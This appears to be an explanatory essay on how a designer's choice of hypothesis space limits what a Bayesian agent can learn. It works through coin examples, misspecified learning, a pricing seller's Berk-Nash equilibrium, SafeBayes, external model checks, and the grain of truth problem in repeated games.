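# Designer-chosen hypothesis spaces and the possibilities an agent cannot consider

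## What a hypothesis space is, and what happens when the truth is missing from it

In statistics and the theory of learning agents, a hypothesis space (also called a hypothesis class or model class) is the set of all descriptions of the world to which an agent can give positive probability. The agent starts with some probability on each description and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. Someone has to choose the set before learning can begin. A statistician chooses it for a statistical model, and an engineer chooses it for a robot or a pricing program, often without thinking of it as a choice. Learning only moves probability among the descriptions in the set, so the agent can never give probability to one the designer left out, whatever it observes.

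### Bayes' rule on one coin

Take an agent whose job is to find out how often a particular coin lands heads. Its designer has allowed two answers: the chance of heads is 0.3, or it is 0.6. Those two answers are the hypothesis space. Before the first toss the agent gives each of them probability one half, and this starting assignment is its prior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, turns the prior into a posterior, meaning the probabilities after the evidence:

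P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(e | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis. Suppose the first toss lands heads. Likelihood times prior is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the 0.3 hypothesis. P(e) is the sum, 0.45, so belief in the 0.6 hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 0.30/0.45 = 2/3. If the next toss lands tails, it falls to 8/15.

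Now suppose the coin is fair. The hypothesis "0.5" has prior probability zero, because the designer did not list it. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by some factor at every toss, so the probability stays at zero. John D. Cook's *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) gives another example, in which a drunk correctly predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Someone who gave the drunk's powers a small prior probability should now give them a larger one, but someone who thought them impossible has to go on thinking so, however many tosses the drunk predicts.

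The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the principle of never giving probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley on the decision-maker who breaks it: "he will never be influenced by any data, which is surely absurd". The rule is good advice for propositions the designer has thought of, but it helps less with those the designer has missed, because the program does not represent them and so cannot give them even a small probability.

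A different problem arises if the coin lands on its edge. Under both hypotheses the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one, so both give the edge probability zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, which makes the update undefined rather than wrong. Theorists usually rule this case out by assumption. Liang (2022) assumes in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that everything an agent can learn has strictly positive prior probability. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the formula for the posterior "when it exists" and then impose conditions under which it does. A working program needs a rule for the edge. It can halt, skip the toss, or record the toss as heads or tails and continue from a false record.

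### Four things a designer fixes

Few hypothesis spaces are typed-out lists like {0.3, 0.6}. Most follow from other decisions, and four of those decisions do much of the excluding.

The outcome space is the list of observations that the hypotheses can assign probability to. For example, a weather diary with columns only for sun, rain and snow has no place to record falling volcanic ash.

Another is the ontology, meaning the kinds of objects, properties and states the agent uses to describe the world. An address book with room for one address per person cannot show that a child spends alternate weeks with each parent. There is a correct address to enter on any given day, but no way to record that the child has two homes. If the book is kept up to date, its entries will describe a child who moves house every week.

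The designer also chooses which kinds of change the agent can consider. In *Incorrect Models*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online series on computational economics, a worker observes a sequence of wages and knows the two distributions they could come from. The worker believes that one of the two was chosen at the start and has generated every wage since. In fact, a coin toss each period determines which distribution that period's wage is drawn from. The worker's model includes both distributions but leaves out the possibility of switching between them.

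The last set is the candidate goals, which matter for any agent that has to work out what somebody wants. Suppose a navigation app learns whether a driver prefers the fastest route, the shortest or the one without tolls. It cannot learn that she takes the river road because she likes the river. If the river road is also fairly short, the app will become fairly confident that she prefers the shortest route.

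Of these omissions, a missing outcome is the one that leaves Bayes' rule undefined, because every hypothesis gives that outcome zero probability. When the gap is in the ontology, the rules of change or the goals, some hypothesis usually still gives each observation a positive probability, so Bayes' rule keeps returning results without an error.

### When the truth is in the space

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis space. An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true environment positive probability, however small. *Embedded World-Models*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay about agents smaller than the world they live in, treats the two terms as synonyms. Game theorists use "grain of truth" to mean positive probability on what the other players will actually do. This is much harder to guarantee because each player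 is part of what the others have to model.

Realizability gives a strong guarantee. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that an agent with a grain of truth will, with probability one, come to forecast as well as somebody who knew the true process from the start. Their more general result requires the agent to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. As observations come in, the largest difference between the agent's forecast and the true one, across all events over the entire future, shrinks to zero. The two forecasts are then said to merge. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the result by saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree, given enough common data. The guarantee applies only to forecasts of what follows from the actions the agent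 actually takes, not to what would have happened had it acted differently.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* compares a case where the theorem's condition fails with one where it holds. In the first, one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain of 75 per cent. Neither changes their mind as they watch the same tosses, so their disagreement about the whole future stays at its maximum of 1 for ever. In the second, a sceptic initially expects heads one time in nine and an optimist eight times in nine, but neither rules out any chance strictly between 0 and 1. Over 600 tosses of a coin with a true 0.65 chance of heads, their disagreement fell from 0.99 to 0.23.

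The sceptic and the optimist spread their probability over a continuum, so neither gives positive probability to any single value, such as 0.65. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem does not apply to that coin, but their forecasts of the next toss still converge on 0.65. In a continuous space, the useful condition is roughly that the prior puts some probability on every neighbourhood of the truth.

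### When the truth is missing

The opposite of realizability is misspecification, in which no hypothesis in the space is true. Misspecification is common. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, remark that Bayesian inference was not designed to work under misspecification, but that people who build classifiers use it that way all the time because they often have no idea what process generates the noise in their data.

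The agent's probabilities still have to add up to one, so its belief has to go somewhere. Where it goes depends on the KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data from the true source. It is the average log-likelihood that the hypothesis loses per observation, compared with the truth. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis that puts it at q, the formula is

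KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth, and infinite when the hypothesis gives probability zero to something that occurs. Two hypotheses can differ from the true probability by the same amount and have different divergences. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.75, hypotheses of 0.6 and 0.9 are both off by 0.15, but their divergences are about 0.050 and 0.092 nats. The divergence is larger for 0.9 because that hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 0.1, when the true chance is 0.25.

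Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside the set of best-fitting hypotheses, meaning those in the space with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk called this set the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger spaces.

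Liang outlines the argument for two hypotheses. The agent's belief can be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities. Each observation adds the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods. That term is the difference between two losses, one for each hypothesis, where a loss is the log of the ratio between the observation's true probability and its likelihood under the hypothesis. The long-run averages of these losses are the two KL divergences. By the law of large numbers, the total after t observations is therefore roughly t times the gap between the divergences. However small the gap, a large enough t makes the agent nearly certain of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

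In the earlier example of a fair coin and an agent that allows only 0.3 or 0.6, the divergences are about 0.087 nats for 0.3 and 0.020 nats for 0.6, a gap of about 0.067 nats per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the expected log-odds in favour of 0.6 are about 67 nats, or odds of about 10²⁹ to one, so the agent is almost certain of a false hypothesis. The standard deviation of that total is about 20 nats, so even a run two standard deviations below average leaves the odds in the hundreds of billions to one.

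Adding more wrong hypotheses does not help unless one of them fits better than those already there. Esponda and Pouzo consider the same coin with four candidate values, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent still ends up believing 0.6.

A standard statistical test would have caught the mistake. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 heads is more than six standard deviations too low. Bayes' rule contains no such check, because it only compares the hypotheses in the space with one another. Liang gives an extreme example in which an agent sees the same result every time. For the coin here, that would mean heads on every toss. The agent would grow more confident in 0.6 even as the record became less probable under 0.6, and it would still forecast tails for 40 per cent of future tosses.

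How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. MIRI points out that even without realizability, Bayesian updating guarantees that the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its space by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. The coin agent's total loss therefore never exceeds that of the 0.6 hypothesis by more than 0.69 nats. Its loss relative to the truth has no such limit and grows by about 0.02 nats per toss. This is nearly harmless if the agent only has to guess the next toss, but not if it bets. An agent that believes the probability of heads is 0.6 will pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, and will lose five cents per ticket on average. The analysis is more complicated when the agent's own actions determine which data it sees. The same MIRI essay lists other things that can fail, including calibration, estimates of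 averages and the identification of causes.

The agent's beliefs may also never settle. If the space is {0.25, 0.75} and the coin is fair, the two hypotheses fit equally badly, and each toss triples the odds in favour of one of them. Five more heads than tails puts the odds at 243 to one for 0.75. Esponda and Pouzo explain that the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75. Berk had already shown that convergence can fail in this way.

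The results can be even worse with infinitely many hypotheses. Grünwald and Langford built a classification problem in which Bayesian updating never converges on the best hypothesis, even if the prior gives that hypothesis nearly all the weight. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), most of the probability is always on some bad hypothesis, but which one keeps changing.

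### Missing, improbable or indistinguishable

A missing hypothesis is easily confused with one that the agent merely thinks very unlikely. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 to the coin agent's space with a prior of one in a million, and splits the rest evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the resulting beliefs if exactly half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Belief in 0.6, with 0.5 missing | Belief in 0.5, with 0.5 missing | Belief in 0.5, starting at one in a million |
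|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 66% | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0 | 0.0015% |
| 1,000 | all but about 1 part in 10²⁹ | 0 | 99.9% |

For the first hundred tosses the two agents are almost indistinguishable from outside, as both move towards 0.6. The one with the tiny prior reverses direction at about 640 tosses, while the other never does. On the log-odds scale, one in a million is about −13.8, which a finite run of tosses can overcome. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that a probability of exactly zero is infinitely far away. A very low prior does delay learning. In 80 simulated runs by QuantEcon, the beliefs of the sceptic and the optimist converged most slowly on coins that almost never landed heads, where the optimist had put next to no prior probability.

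A hypothesis can also be in the space while the data cannot distinguish it from a rival. Suppose a fuel gauge reads "full" day after day. Perhaps the tank is full and the gauge works, or perhaps the tank is empty and the gauge is stuck. Both hypotheses give the readings the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them where the prior set it. Statisticians say that such a pair is not identified. More readings would not change the ratio, but checking the tank with a dipstick would settle the question, because the agent already has both hypotheses in its space. No observation can lead the agent that lacks 0.5 to the right answer, because Bayes' rule cannot add a hypothesis to the space.

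## A seller and a regression whose models exclude the truth

The coin agent in the last section only watched, so its beliefs had no effect on the tosses. A seller's beliefs affect her data because they determine the price she sets, and the price determines which sales figures she collects. She then uses those figures to update her beliefs. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) worked out where this loop can settle when the seller's hypothesis space leaves out the true demand.

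### The seller with two prices

The seller is a monopolist with no costs who charges either 2 or 10 each day. She sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. A seller who knew these figures would always charge 2.

The seller believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, and she uses Bayes' rule to learn a and b. A straight line is the right form, since a = 42 and b = 4 give the true averages of 34 at price 2 and 2 at price 10. But she allows only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, so the true values lie slightly outside her hypothesis space.

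Her beliefs will move towards the pairs (a, b) with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between their means. She sees sales only at the price she charges, so each price counts in proportion to how often she charges it. If she charges 2 with probability σ, the divergence is

K = ½σ(34 − (a − 2b))² + ½(1 − σ)(2 − (a − 10b))²

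She expects revenue of 2(a − 2b) from the low price and 10(a − 10b) from the high one, so she prefers the high price whenever a is greater than 12b.

Suppose she always charges 10. Then only the second term of K matters, and it is zero for every pair with a = 10b + 2. Her space contains a line of such pairs, from (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5). They all correctly predict sales of 2 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 20. They also predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at a price of 2, so she lowers her price to 2.

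Now suppose she always charges 2. Only the first term matters, and (40, 3) is the only pair in her space that makes it zero. This pair correctly predicts sales of 34 units at the low price. It also predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so she switches to charging 10 but actually sells 2 units.

Neither price can last on its own, which leaves a mixture of the two. To keep charging both, she has to expect the same revenue from each, so a must equal 12b. If she charges 2 more than 15 days in 16, the best-fitting a is the highest she allows, 40, and equal revenue then requires b = 40/12 = 10/3. With a fixed at 40, setting the derivative of K with respect to b to zero gives

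b = (380 − 368σ) / (100 − 96σ)

This equals 10/3 when σ = 35/36. In the long run she charges 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the remaining day.

| What she charges | Best-fitting (a, b) | Revenue she expects at 2 | Revenue she expects at 10 | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5) | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | Switches to 2 |
| Always 2 | (40, 3) | 68 | 100 | Switches to 10 |
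| 2 on 35 days in 36 | (40, 10/3) | 66.7 | 66.7 | Carries on |
| True values | (42, 4) | 68 | 20 | |

Some hypotheses in her space would serve her well. If she were certain of (40, 3.5), the corner nearest the truth, she would expect 66 from the low price and 50 from the high one, and would rightly charge 2 for ever. But sales at the low price fit (40, 3) better than (40, 3.5), so the longer she charges 2, the more she doubts that it is the better price.

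She would not notice the mistake from her accounts either. Over 36 days she expects to take 2,400, and on average she does, because she slightly underestimates revenue on the 35 cheap days and badly overestimates it on the expensive one. The two errors cancel exactly, as they must whenever b is free to take its best-fitting value. Always charging 2 would have brought in 2,448. With these numbers the mistake, which she never corrects, costs her only about 2 per cent of her revenue.

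### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The seller's resting point is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent behaves optimally given its belief, and the belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data this behaviour produces. Each action counts towards the fit in proportion to how often the agent takes it. The equilibrium is named after Berk, whose theorem covers data that do not depend on the learner, and John Nash, whose equilibrium also requires optimal behaviour but requires correct beliefs as well.

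Economists already knew that an agent with a correct model can stay wrong about an action it never tries. More experimentation fixes that problem but not the seller's, because she keeps trying both prices and still expects 66.7 from a price that brings in 20.

Under Esponda and Pouzo's convergence theorem, if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes small random shocks to the value of each action, so a nearly indifferent seller sometimes chooses one action and sometimes another without deliberately randomising. It does not guarantee that behaviour settles, and some equilibria cannot be reached from any starting belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove a partial converse for agents whose errors in choosing the best action shrink to zero over time, provided that all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions the agent takes. The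 agents in these theorems care only about today's payoff, though an extension covers agents who plan ahead.

The theorem also needs a condition about zero probabilities. Esponda and Pouzo show why with an example that has no Berk-Nash equilibrium. An agent chooses between two actions, A and B, whose true chances of success are 1/4 and 3/4. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, A never succeeds and B has a 3/4 chance of success. Under the second, both have a 1/4 chance. Given the payoffs, the agent prefers A if it believes the first hypothesis and B if it believes the second. A single success with A permanently eliminates the first hypothesis. From then on the agent chooses B and expects it to succeed a quarter of the time, but sees it succeed three quarters of the time, exactly as the eliminated hypothesis predicted.

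Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a special case of the seller's problem and, as Esponda and Pouzo report, showed that no single price is a steady state. The numbers above illustrate the resulting cycle. While a stays at 40, an average day at the high price points to b = 3.8 and an average day at the low price points to b = 3. The high-price day counts 25 times as much because its price is five times as high, so after one day at 10, the seller needs about 35 days at 2 before the high price looks attractive again.

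Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) note that little is known about when beliefs converge if a misspecified learner's own actions generate the data. They prove convergence for a class of problems with continuous actions in which a single number sums up the agent's beliefs. The seller's problem is not in that class because she has only two prices to choose from and two unknowns to learn.

A false model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax, in which the rate on each extra pound rises with income, but who believes the schedule is a straight line. If the line can have any starting point and slope, and fluctuations in income are normally distributed, she learns the correct average rate on an extra pound at the income she chooses, and she works as much as she would if she knew the true schedule. If she instead believes that tax is a fixed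 proportion of income, she learns the average rate on her whole income, which is lower than the rate on her last pound, so she works too much. Both models exclude the true schedule, but only the second gives her the wrong rate on an extra pound, which is the rate that determines how much she should work.

In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so a better one usually follows a bad one whatever the instructor does. An instructor who does not allow for this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and criticises some students who did better than average. If undeserved criticism does almost no harm to the instructor's reputation, the instructor praises hardly anybody.

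### People who learn with a wrong model

The seller in these calculations follows Bayes' rule exactly. People might abandon a failing model more quickly or more slowly than the seller does. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, ran an experiment in which the wrong model was the one people tend to hold already. Their main comparison used 128 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

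The students saw a pool of 100 projects, 15 of which were successes. In each round, a computer drew a project at random and ran a test that was right 80 per cent of the time. The students stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative, and then saw the test result and whether the project was a success. They did this for 200 rounds, with all past results on the screen.

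Half the students knew the number of successes and the accuracy of the test, so they could have calculated the chance of success at the start. Of all draws, 12 per cent are successes that test positive and 17 per cent are failures that test positive, so the chance of success after a positive test is 12/29, or 41 per cent. But 56 per cent of these students first estimated the chance at 80 per cent after a positive test and 20 per cent after a negative one, which ignores how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The other half of the students did not know the figures and could learn only from the results.

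After a positive test, the informed students' average belief fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 54 per cent in the last. The uninformed students finished at 46 per cent, so accurate information had left the informed students further from the truth. The whole difference came from informed students who had begun with base-rate neglect, while the other informed students did as well as the uninformed.

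Further versions of the experiment tested why. In one, the computer told informed students after the first round if their answers were incorrect, and their average belief ended at 43 per cent. In another, students could lock in an answer and stop responding to results. Only half the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, against 94 per cent of the uninformed. When the screen showed a running table of how often each test result had gone with success, the final averages were 44 per cent for the informed and 41 per cent for the uninformed. Esponda and colleagues conclude that confidence in a wrong answer led people to give new results too little weight and to pay less attention to them.

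Unlike the seller, who can never leave her wrong model, the students could reach the right answer, since a short message was enough to get them learning. Their experiment shows how slowly people may leave a wrong model even when they are able to. People also leave things out when nobody has told them how the data arise. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) gave participants identical data and found that some consistently ignored variables that mattered, while others relied on irrelevant ones.

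### A regression that prefers bad curves

The seller ends up with the best hypothesis she has, but a learner that only predicts can fail to do even that. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using experiments with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

Their simplest experiment generates each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise. On tails, x and y are both zero. The learner considers polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, when about half the points have no noise. The correct curve, the flat line y = 0, is in the hypothesis space and has a good share of the prior. The points at the origin lie on this line, so they ought to make it easier to find.

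They have the opposite effect. After 100 points the learner had fitted a curve that followed the noise and predicted badly. When it used only the noisy points, for which its assumption was true, it did very well.

In the main experiments, the learner chose among up to 50 input variables, only four of which affected y. Ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well when the noise had constant variance. When half the points were noiseless, the learner's average squared error over roughly the first 100 points, averaged across 30 runs, was about three times that of the best model in the space. The learner recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer with 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, though they do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many variables.

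Giving the learner more hypotheses, the most obvious repair, can make the problem worse. Extra variables did no harm when the assumption about the noise was correct, but they did harm when it was wrong, because they added more curves without adding the missing kind of noise.

A false hypothesis can stay ahead by luck for longer when the learner's hypothesis space excludes the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen give a learner two hypotheses about a coin's chance of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the true chance is 0.8, the probability that 50 tosses favour 0.2 is about 2 in 100,000. If the true chance is 0.6, that probability is about 1 in 10, even though 0.8 is still the better hypothesis. In a space with many bad hypotheses, some are likely to be ahead at any given time.

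The main reason is that a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and the average can imitate noise that varies with x even when no single hypothesis can. If many wavy curves all pass close to the origin and spread out elsewhere, averaging their predictions gives a narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wide one away from it. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, and the wavy curves keep their share of the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the average would encode the data in fewer bits than the best single hypothesis.

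The previous section's guarantee on total prediction loss, measured in log-likelihood, still holds here, and the learner does well by that measure. But its squared error is high, and it underestimates how high that error will be. The guarantee doesn't protect anyone who uses the regression to find out which variables matter or to predict a value of y.

### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair changes how much each observation counts. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

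P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h)^η × P(h)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. At η = 0.5 each observation moves the log-odds half as far as it would under Bayes' rule. The prior then has more influence, so in a regression it suppresses the wavy curves for longer.

The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so an algorithm named SafeBayes estimates it from the data. It tries a list of values, which ran from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiments. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected loss when a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the current posterior, predicts the next point. It then picks the value with the smallest total loss. Scoring hypotheses one at a time is the important step, because bad curves then get a high loss even if their average predicts well. The usual Bayesian method for choosing η scores the average,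 so it tends to give a value near 1, which doesn't fix the problem.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was true and far better when the assumption was false. Standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had serious problems with the same data.

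Grünwald and van Ommen give a mathematical reason to expect this. They show that with a small enough η, the update is identical to ordinary Bayesian updating on a different hypothesis space that contains the truth. Nobody could write that space down in advance, since its definition uses the true distribution, but because it exists, the standard convergence results apply. Lowering η also makes learning slower.

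The evidence comes mainly from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen". They also cite work by de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real data sets. They say in the *Supplementary material* that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by misspecification.

A lower learning rate would not fix the seller's problem. SafeBayes helps a learner settle on the best hypothesis in its space, and the seller's beliefs already do that. Lowering η does not change which pair (a, b) has the smallest divergence, so she would reach (40, 10/3) more slowly and then charge the same prices.

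### Checking the model from outside

Statisticians often notice when a false model is failing. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi base their account of Bayesian statistics on this fact in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). On their view, Bayes' rule is a way of working out what follows from a model, and a good statistician then tries to refute the model. A common method is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. If the two differ in a way that matters, the statistician thinks of a new hypothesis, changes the model and starts again.

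A contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) contrasts this with the received view, on which Bayesian modelling is a formal process of induction. It adds that Gelman regards the philosophy as underdeveloped. Even so, the approach easily handles both of this section's examples. A plot of the regression data would show half the points in one place. The seller's model predicts sales of about 6.7 units at the high price, with a standard deviation of 1. She actually sells about 2, so a typical day at that price falls 4.7 standard deviations below the forecast, and one such day would be enough to make a statistician suspicious.

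If the seller is a pricing program that runs unattended, no statistician is there to look at the figures, but its designer can program a check. A check that compares sales with the forecast separately at each price would expose the problem at once, while one that compares only total revenue would miss it because the errors cancel. The designer also has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. With a threshold of three standard deviations and one check a day, even a program with a correct model would raise a false alarm about once a year.

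The program must also have some way to respond to an alarm. SafeBayes is, loosely speaking, an automatic check with a built-in response. Grünwald and van Ommen make the same comparison, because the algorithm lowers the learning rate sharply only when the posterior fails to concentrate. A program that finds its sales forecasts badly wrong has no such built-in response. It can infer from the alarm that something is missing, but not that a should be 42 and b should be 4. It could widen its ranges if the designer had provided for that, return to a price that a person has approved, or stop and call somebody.

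The designer also cannot let the program decide whether checking is worthwhile, because the program gives probability one to the claim that the truth lies within its ranges. It therefore calculates no expected benefit from a check that could only show that the truth lies outside them, and would have reason to skip the check if it took even a little time or money. The students who locked in their answers early made a similar judgement about the results they could still have seen. For a person to do the checking instead, the program has to record its forecasts and sales at each price, and the person has to read those records.

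## Two players who must each imagine the other

The seller's designer could have repaired her model by widening two ranges, because her customers buy the same amounts whatever she believes about them. The repair is harder when an agent has to learn about another learner. Each player in a game has to learn how the other acts, and the other acts on beliefs about the first. Widening one player's hypothesis space may change how that player acts, and so change what the other player's hypothesis space has to contain.

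Game theorists study the problem in repeated games, where the same players meet many times and see all of each other's past actions. A strategy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, for every possible history of play. A player's hypothesis space is the set of strategies that the player thinks the other might be using. A best response is a strategy that earns the most on average, given the player's beliefs. Suppose the players expect their opponents to use strategies from a certain class. The grain of truth problem is how to choose a fairly broad class that also includes these players' own best responses.

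### Matching pennies

Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails, then both reveal their pennies at the same time. Ann wins the round if the pennies match, and Ben wins if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose heads with probability one half.

Suppose each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and gives equal prior weight to every value from 0 to 1. After seeing h heads in n rounds, a player uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of heads in the next round as (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each player then shows the face more likely to win, or heads if the two are equally likely. The first 28 rounds go as follows.

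| Rounds | Ann shows | Ben shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Ann |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Ben |
| 4–6 | Tails | Tails | Ann |
| 7–10 | Tails | Heads | Ben |
| 11–15 | Heads | Heads | Ann |
| 16–21 | Heads | Tails | Ben |
| 22–28 | Tails | Tails | Ann |

Each winning streak is one round longer than the last. Anybody reading the table would notice this, but Ann and Ben cannot, because every hypothesis they have describes a coin whose tosses don't depend on earlier ones. Before round 29, Ann puts the chance that Ben shows heads at 11/30, so she shows tails and gives herself a 63 per cent chance of winning. But Ben is certain to show heads, and Ann loses the next eight rounds.

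Both hypothesis spaces contain every fixed probability of heads, but neither player actually plays heads with a fixed probability. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, notes that this mismatch occurs with any beliefs of this kind unless one action is always at least as good as the other. Each player is in effect certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent. Over a long game, the share of heads approaches one half for both players, so an observer who only counted heads would think the players had found the equilibrium.

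### When rational players do learn

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a condition under which such players learn to predict each other. The condition, called absolute continuity, requires each player to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies the players have actually chosen. This is Blackwell and Dubins's condition for merging forecasts, applied to every player. It holds if each player has a grain of truth about the others' strategies. Each player must also know their own payoffs and play a best response to their own beliefs, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' forecasts of future play then become accurate. They also proved that, for any positive ε, the players' behavior comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain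 more than ε by switching strategy.

Ann and Ben fail the condition. The infinite sequence that begins in the table is certain to occur, but Ann gives it probability zero, even though she gives every finite stretch of it a positive probability.

Kalai and Lehrer also gave an example of a class of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round number t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t and defects afterwards. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. All of these strategies switch to permanent defection as soon as the opponent defects.

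A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies only has to decide when to defect first. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. If nobody has defected yet, a reasonably patient player who becomes convinced that the opponent will defect in round 100 does best to defect in round 99. The best response is in the class whatever the player's prior. The two players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

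However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the class stops working if one adds tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players have defected, it can be worth cooperating once to find out whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

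### Why broad classes fail

Two kinds of class avoid the problem but are not much use. If a pair of strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, the class can consist of that pair alone, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior over it leads to accurate forecasts of every strategy. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will go left or right, some strategy goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. Against this opponent, the rule never gives the actual move a probability above one half.

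Every prior therefore fails against some opponents. What matters is whether those include the opponents a player is likely to meet. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games they include the opponent who plays a best response, as long as the players' hypothesis spaces are not tailored to the game. He called a class of strategies neutral if it meets five conditions:

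- The choice of class does not depend on the payoffs.
- The class treats the players alike and treats the actions alike.
- If it contains a strategy, it contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
- It does not shrink when a player gets more actions to choose from.
- For every strategy in it that randomises, it also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the random one might have taken.

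The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs over a neutral class of strategies let both of them learn to predict every strategy in the class and also find a best response inside it. In matching pennies and several other well-known games, this holds no matter how patient the players are.

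The argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Suppose the class contains a deterministic strategy s for Ann. By neutrality it also contains a strategy for Ben that predicts s's next move and shows the other face. If Ann plays s against it, she loses every round, although she could win half of them by tossing her penny. If she could learn to predict Ben, she would see this and give up s. So s can be a best response only if Ann is so sure Ben will not use the counter-strategy that she could never learn to predict it. Letting her randomise does not help. A randomising strategy is a best response only if the actions it chooses between are equally good, so the deterministic strategies within its range are best responses too. The last neutrality condition puts one of those in the class, and the same argument rules it out.

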